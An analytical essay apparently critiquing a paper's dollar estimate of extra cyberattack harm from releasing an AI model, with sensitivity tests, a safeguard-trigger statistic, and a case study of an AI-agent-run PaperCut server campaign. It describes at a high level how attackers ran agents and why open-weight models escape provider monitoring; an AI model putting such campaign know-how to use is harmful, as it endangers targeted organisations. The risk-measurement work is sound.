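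Correcting this takes more than replacing one number. Using 8.4% for the extra attempts lowers the total to $52.4 billion. But if 8.4% is the success rate without AI, and AT3 attacks cost the $150 billion a year that the table assumes, there must be about six times as many attempts, or each success must cost about six times as much. If the extra attempts still succeed 60% of the time, the total rises to $157 billion.

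### The dominant input

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time and recording how much the result changes. The table shows how changing some of the inputs affects the $67.9 billion estimate.

| Change | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anchor of $100 billion or $1 trillion instead of $500 billion | $13.6 billion or $135.8 billion |
| Half or twice as many extra attempts | $33.9 billion or $135.8 billion |
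| AT3 success rate at either end of the range score's 95% interval (26% or 88%) | $57.7 billion or $76.3 billion |
| AT3 success rate multiplied by the paper's 60% chance of getting in | $60.7 billion |
| AT3 success rate of zero | $49.9 billion |

The anchor and the number of extra attempts affect the total much more than the range score, which is the only measured input. If AI led to no extra attempts, the total would be zero however capable the model was. A model that never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion, about 50 times the reference point, so readers can't use the total to tell a dangerous model from a fairly harmless one.

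About 73% of the harm comes from AT1 and AT2, mostly from phishing and email fraud. Anterola and colleagues say that this is a modelling choice rather than a finding. The $500 billion anchor alone is consistent with a wide range of estimates. Under the same assumptions, the added harm would be $120 billion if all $500 billion came from phishing, and $0.1 billion if it all came from national-scale compromises.

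### Gross or net of defence

The $67.9 billion is gross harm, because the calculation sets the benefits to defenders at zero. Anterola and colleagues test this by assuming that defensive AI prevents some or all of the added harm in AT1 and AT2, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. The total falls to $43.1 billion if half of that harm is prevented and to about $18 billion if all of it is.

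The test is too narrow because it removes only harm that AI added. Defenders with the same model could also stop attacks that would have happened without it. If defenders prevented 14% of the $500 billion in baseline harm, the net harm from public access would be zero. Nobody has measured that percentage, so we can't tell from this calculation whether public access would do more harm than good.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

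The paper gives one figure for each release condition and recalculates it for three values of the anchor. A fuller analysis would vary the other inputs too. Suppose the 90% range for the number of extra attempts runs from a third of the assumed number to three times it (an invented range), and that this uncertainty and the anchor's are independent and lognormal. The 90% range for the added harm is then about $9 billion to $210 billion.

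This affects how strict the safeguards need to be. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to 1.5% of the public level to bring the added harm below $1 billion. Over the wider range, that target could be from 0.5% to 11%. A company could meet an 11% target with much weaker identity checks than it would need for 0.5%.

### Agreement with history

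The worm survey failed this check because respondents' baselines for expected damage were at least ten times the historical average. The top tier of this calculation has a similar problem. Twelve attempts a year at a 10% success rate mean 1.2 national-scale compromises a year at $10 billion each, roughly the cost of NotPetya. The table also implies six infrastructure disruptions a year at $3 billion each, and attacks on that scale would be hard to miss.

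The error barely changes the AT5 rows, where AI adds almost nothing. But to keep the $500 billion total, the $30 billion of baseline losses in AT5 would have to be reassigned. Reassigning them to phishing would raise the added harm by $7.2 billion.

Recent exploitation records can be used to check the claim that AI brings more attacks. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers exploited roughly 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as before, even though more vulnerabilities were published. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%. These records show no surge in exploitation up to June. They can't be used to check the phishing and fraud rows, since those attacks often need no software flaw.

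### A prediction that could fail

An increase of $67.9 billion would raise global losses by about 14%. Nobody could detect that increase, because the 90% interval for total global losses runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% between 2024 and 2025, an even larger rise, before Mythos Preview existed.

The individual rows give more specific predictions. For example, the table implies 3,000 successful ransomware attacks or network takeovers at large firms each year on top of a baseline of 25,000. Incident-response firms and insurers could look for this 12% rise, although they would need to separate it from other trends.

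The estimate also needs a date by which the harm should appear. The paper's figure for added harm doubles to $135.8 billion a year if a company releases the model's weights. The weights of the comparable GLM-5.3 have been public since August 2026, so this prediction can now be tested. But without a stated time for attackers to adopt the model, a defender of the estimate could dismiss any year without the predicted harm as too early.

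### The authors' replies

Anterola and colleagues anticipate most of these objections. They reply that the inputs only illustrate the method, that the estimate for public access exceeds the $1 billion reference point for every value in the anchor's range, and that their proposed trigger for safeguards doesn't depend on the dollar total.

The first reply is fair, as long as nobody quotes the $67.9 billion as a forecast. The second is true when only the anchor changes. With a $100 billion anchor, an 8.4% success rate in AT3, and defensive AI that prevents 75% of the added harm in AT1 and AT2, the total is about $3 billion. If AI also led to only a third of the assumed extra attempts, the total would be about $1 billion. The conclusion therefore holds under assumptions much less favorable to it, but it still concerns gross harm.

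The third reply is also correct. The trigger requires stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate on the 32-step range is distinguishable from zero, whatever the losses might be. However, one lucky run can set off the trigger, which the proposed statistical rule is meant to prevent. The rule applies when the lower end of the exact confidence interval is above zero, and one success in ten runs already gives a lower end of 0.25%. A model with a true completion rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of setting off the trigger in ten runs. If the rule required a lower end above 5%, the model would need at least three successes in ten runs.

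### The PaperCut campaign

An analyst can use a real attack campaign to check some of the inputs that the tables do not specify. PaperCut makes print-management software that many schools and offices run on their own servers. On 27 August 2026, it released emergency updates and disclosed that attackers were exploiting its software.

GreyNoise, which records attacks through a worldwide network of sensors, tracked what happened next. On 31 August, a probably Russian-speaking attacker began using AI to develop exploits for two of the flaws, and broke into the first real target just under four hours later. The next day, hundreds of AI agents started the main campaign and broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model through OpenAI's Codex software. By the afternoon of 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations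 in 48 countries.

Field Effect's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Chained in Active Attacks* (2026) reports that about 1,000 PaperCut servers were reachable from the internet on 31 August. The attacker's list had 1,005 addresses that afternoon. In *Hackers Are Probing PaperCut Servers, and 47% Still Have No Patch*, Paganini (2026) reports that 47% of roughly 2,500 installations tracked by the security company Huntress were unpatched. If the same share of the reachable servers was unpatched, about 470 were vulnerable.

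The 440 compromised servers would then be 94% of the vulnerable ones. That share is suspiciously high, because many of the attacks failed at first. Huntress's installations may not have been typical of servers on the open internet, or the count of 1,000 may have been too low. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* found 4,107 addresses on the attacker's broadest list, though it isn't clear how many were live PaperCut servers.

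### Which inputs the campaign informs

| Model input | Evidence from the campaign |
|---|---|
| Exposure | About 1,000 reachable servers, at least 440 of them vulnerable |
| Time to exploitation | Four days from disclosure to the start of work, then under four hours to the first break-in |
| Attempts per attacker | At least 517 targets in one run |
| Success rate for getting in | About 44% of reachable servers |
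| Success rate for taking over the network | At least 12 of 395 organisations (3%) |
| Harm per success | No loss figures yet |

The success rate depends on what counts as success. Blackpoint Cyber found that the attacker's software attacked 517 targets on 1 September, and that a log from that day listed 291 failures. If both records cover the same run, 226 attacks succeeded, or 44%. But in 60 of the failures, the attacker had already run code on the server and failed only to create an administrator account. Counting those as break-ins raises the rate to 55%.

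The 3% takeover rate isn't directly comparable to the 60% in AT3. GreyNoise reports that the attacker didn't immediately follow up on every break-in. Twelve takeovers would match a 60% rate if the attacker had seriously tried to take over only 20 networks. That is unlikely, because the logs show the software attempting later stages of the attack on hundreds of systems, but they don't show how many times it attempted a full takeover. The DeepSeek model may also have been weaker than Mythos Preview.

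The campaign gives a better sense of scale. At 12 networks per campaign, the table's 3,000 additional takeovers a year would require 250 campaigns, or nearly five a week.

The harm is still unknown. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, deploy ransomware or pass the access to others. NCSC Ireland's advisory of 2 September, *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in PaperCut MF/NG* (2026), listed ransomware use as "N/A". If each of the 395 organisations lost $550,000, the table's figure for ransomware at smaller firms, the total would be $217 million. If the attacker never used the access, the cost would be mostly investigation and repair.

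The number of victims doesn't measure uplift either, because other attackers might have compromised some of the 440 servers anyway. Huntress' *PaperCut Actively Exploited* found break-ins at two customers, and watchTowr, another security company, watched an attacker fail to install a tool, then fix the bug and return an hour later. If other attackers would have compromised 300 of the servers anyway (an invented number), the AI-run campaign added 140.

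### Why incident records are biased

Investigators know this campaign unusually well because the attacker was careless. Blackpoint Cyber found the tools and logs in a directory that anyone could open, and GreyNoise had been watching the same server since July. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit* also relies on directories that an attacker left open. Careful attackers leave fewer records, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless ones. Several reports may also describe the same campaign, so an analyst who counts reports would count it more than once.

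Detection also depends on which model the attacker uses. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case the company found by monitoring use of its own model. No company can monitor an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers. If attackers shift from closed to open-weight models, recorded AI attacks could therefore fall while the true number rises.

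Failed attacks seldom become public. The 291 failures are known only because of the open directory, and without them the campaign would look like it had always succeeded. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports another AI-run campaign with more than 460 targets and no autonomous break-ins. The attacker compromised three victims by hand. Researchers still thought the AI had come close, because targets with weaker default settings would have been vulnerable. An analyst who knew of only one of these campaigns could conclude that AI agents nearly always succeed or that they never do, depending on which one.

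Finally, investigators often can't tell how much of the work AI did. In the 2025 case, Anthropic put the share at 80% to 90%, a figure that met with scepticism, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. For PaperCut, GreyNoise describes hundreds of agents carrying out the attacks, while Blackpoint Cyber stresses that the files don't show fully autonomous exploitation. Both descriptions can be true. A database with a single yes-or-no field for AI use would record this campaign the same way as one in which the attacker used AI only for a minor task, such as correcting spelling.

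An analyst can correct for missed attacks only by assuming a detection rate. Suppose investigators record ten campaigns. If they find a quarter of all campaigns, the total is 40, but if they find somewhere between a tenth and half, the total could be anywhere from 20 to 100. A change in the detection rate can also look like a change in the number of attacks. If investigators go from finding 20% of campaigns to finding 40%, the recorded number doubles even if the actual number stays the same.

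### What to record before a back-test

A back-test compares an estimate with what later happened. PaperCut is a poor back-test of the $67.9 billion estimate because nobody chose the incident, the success measure or the loss figure in advance. With hindsight, an analyst can match the campaign to whichever row of the table makes the estimate look right or wrong.

A fair test would fix the following before the results come in:

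- the AI models covered, who can use them, and the start and end dates;
- the target population, such as every critical flaw in internet-facing software published during those months, including flaws that nobody attacks;
- the stage that counts as success, and whether the unit is a server, an organisation or a campaign;
- the evidence needed to classify an attack as AI-assisted or AI-run, with a separate category for unclear cases;
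- the sources of incident data, the assumed detection rate and a rule for merging reports of the same campaign;
- the number of attacks expected without the new models, based on earlier periods or similar flaws;
- a predicted range for each input as well as for total harm, and the result that would make the analyst change the estimate.

For a flaw like PaperCut's, an analyst could forecast the number of reachable servers, the share unpatched after five days, the share of attacks that succeed and the average loss a year later. Scans would check the first two forecasts within a week, but the analyst might have to wait for insurance claims to check the loss. Separate forecasts also expose errors that would cancel out in the total, such as predicting twice the actual number of victims and half the actual loss per victim.

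An analyst can judge calibration from a series of forecasts, but not from a single miss. Of 20 independent forecasts with 90% ranges, about 18 should contain the outcome. If only ten do, the ranges are too narrow, and the analyst should widen them in the next estimate.
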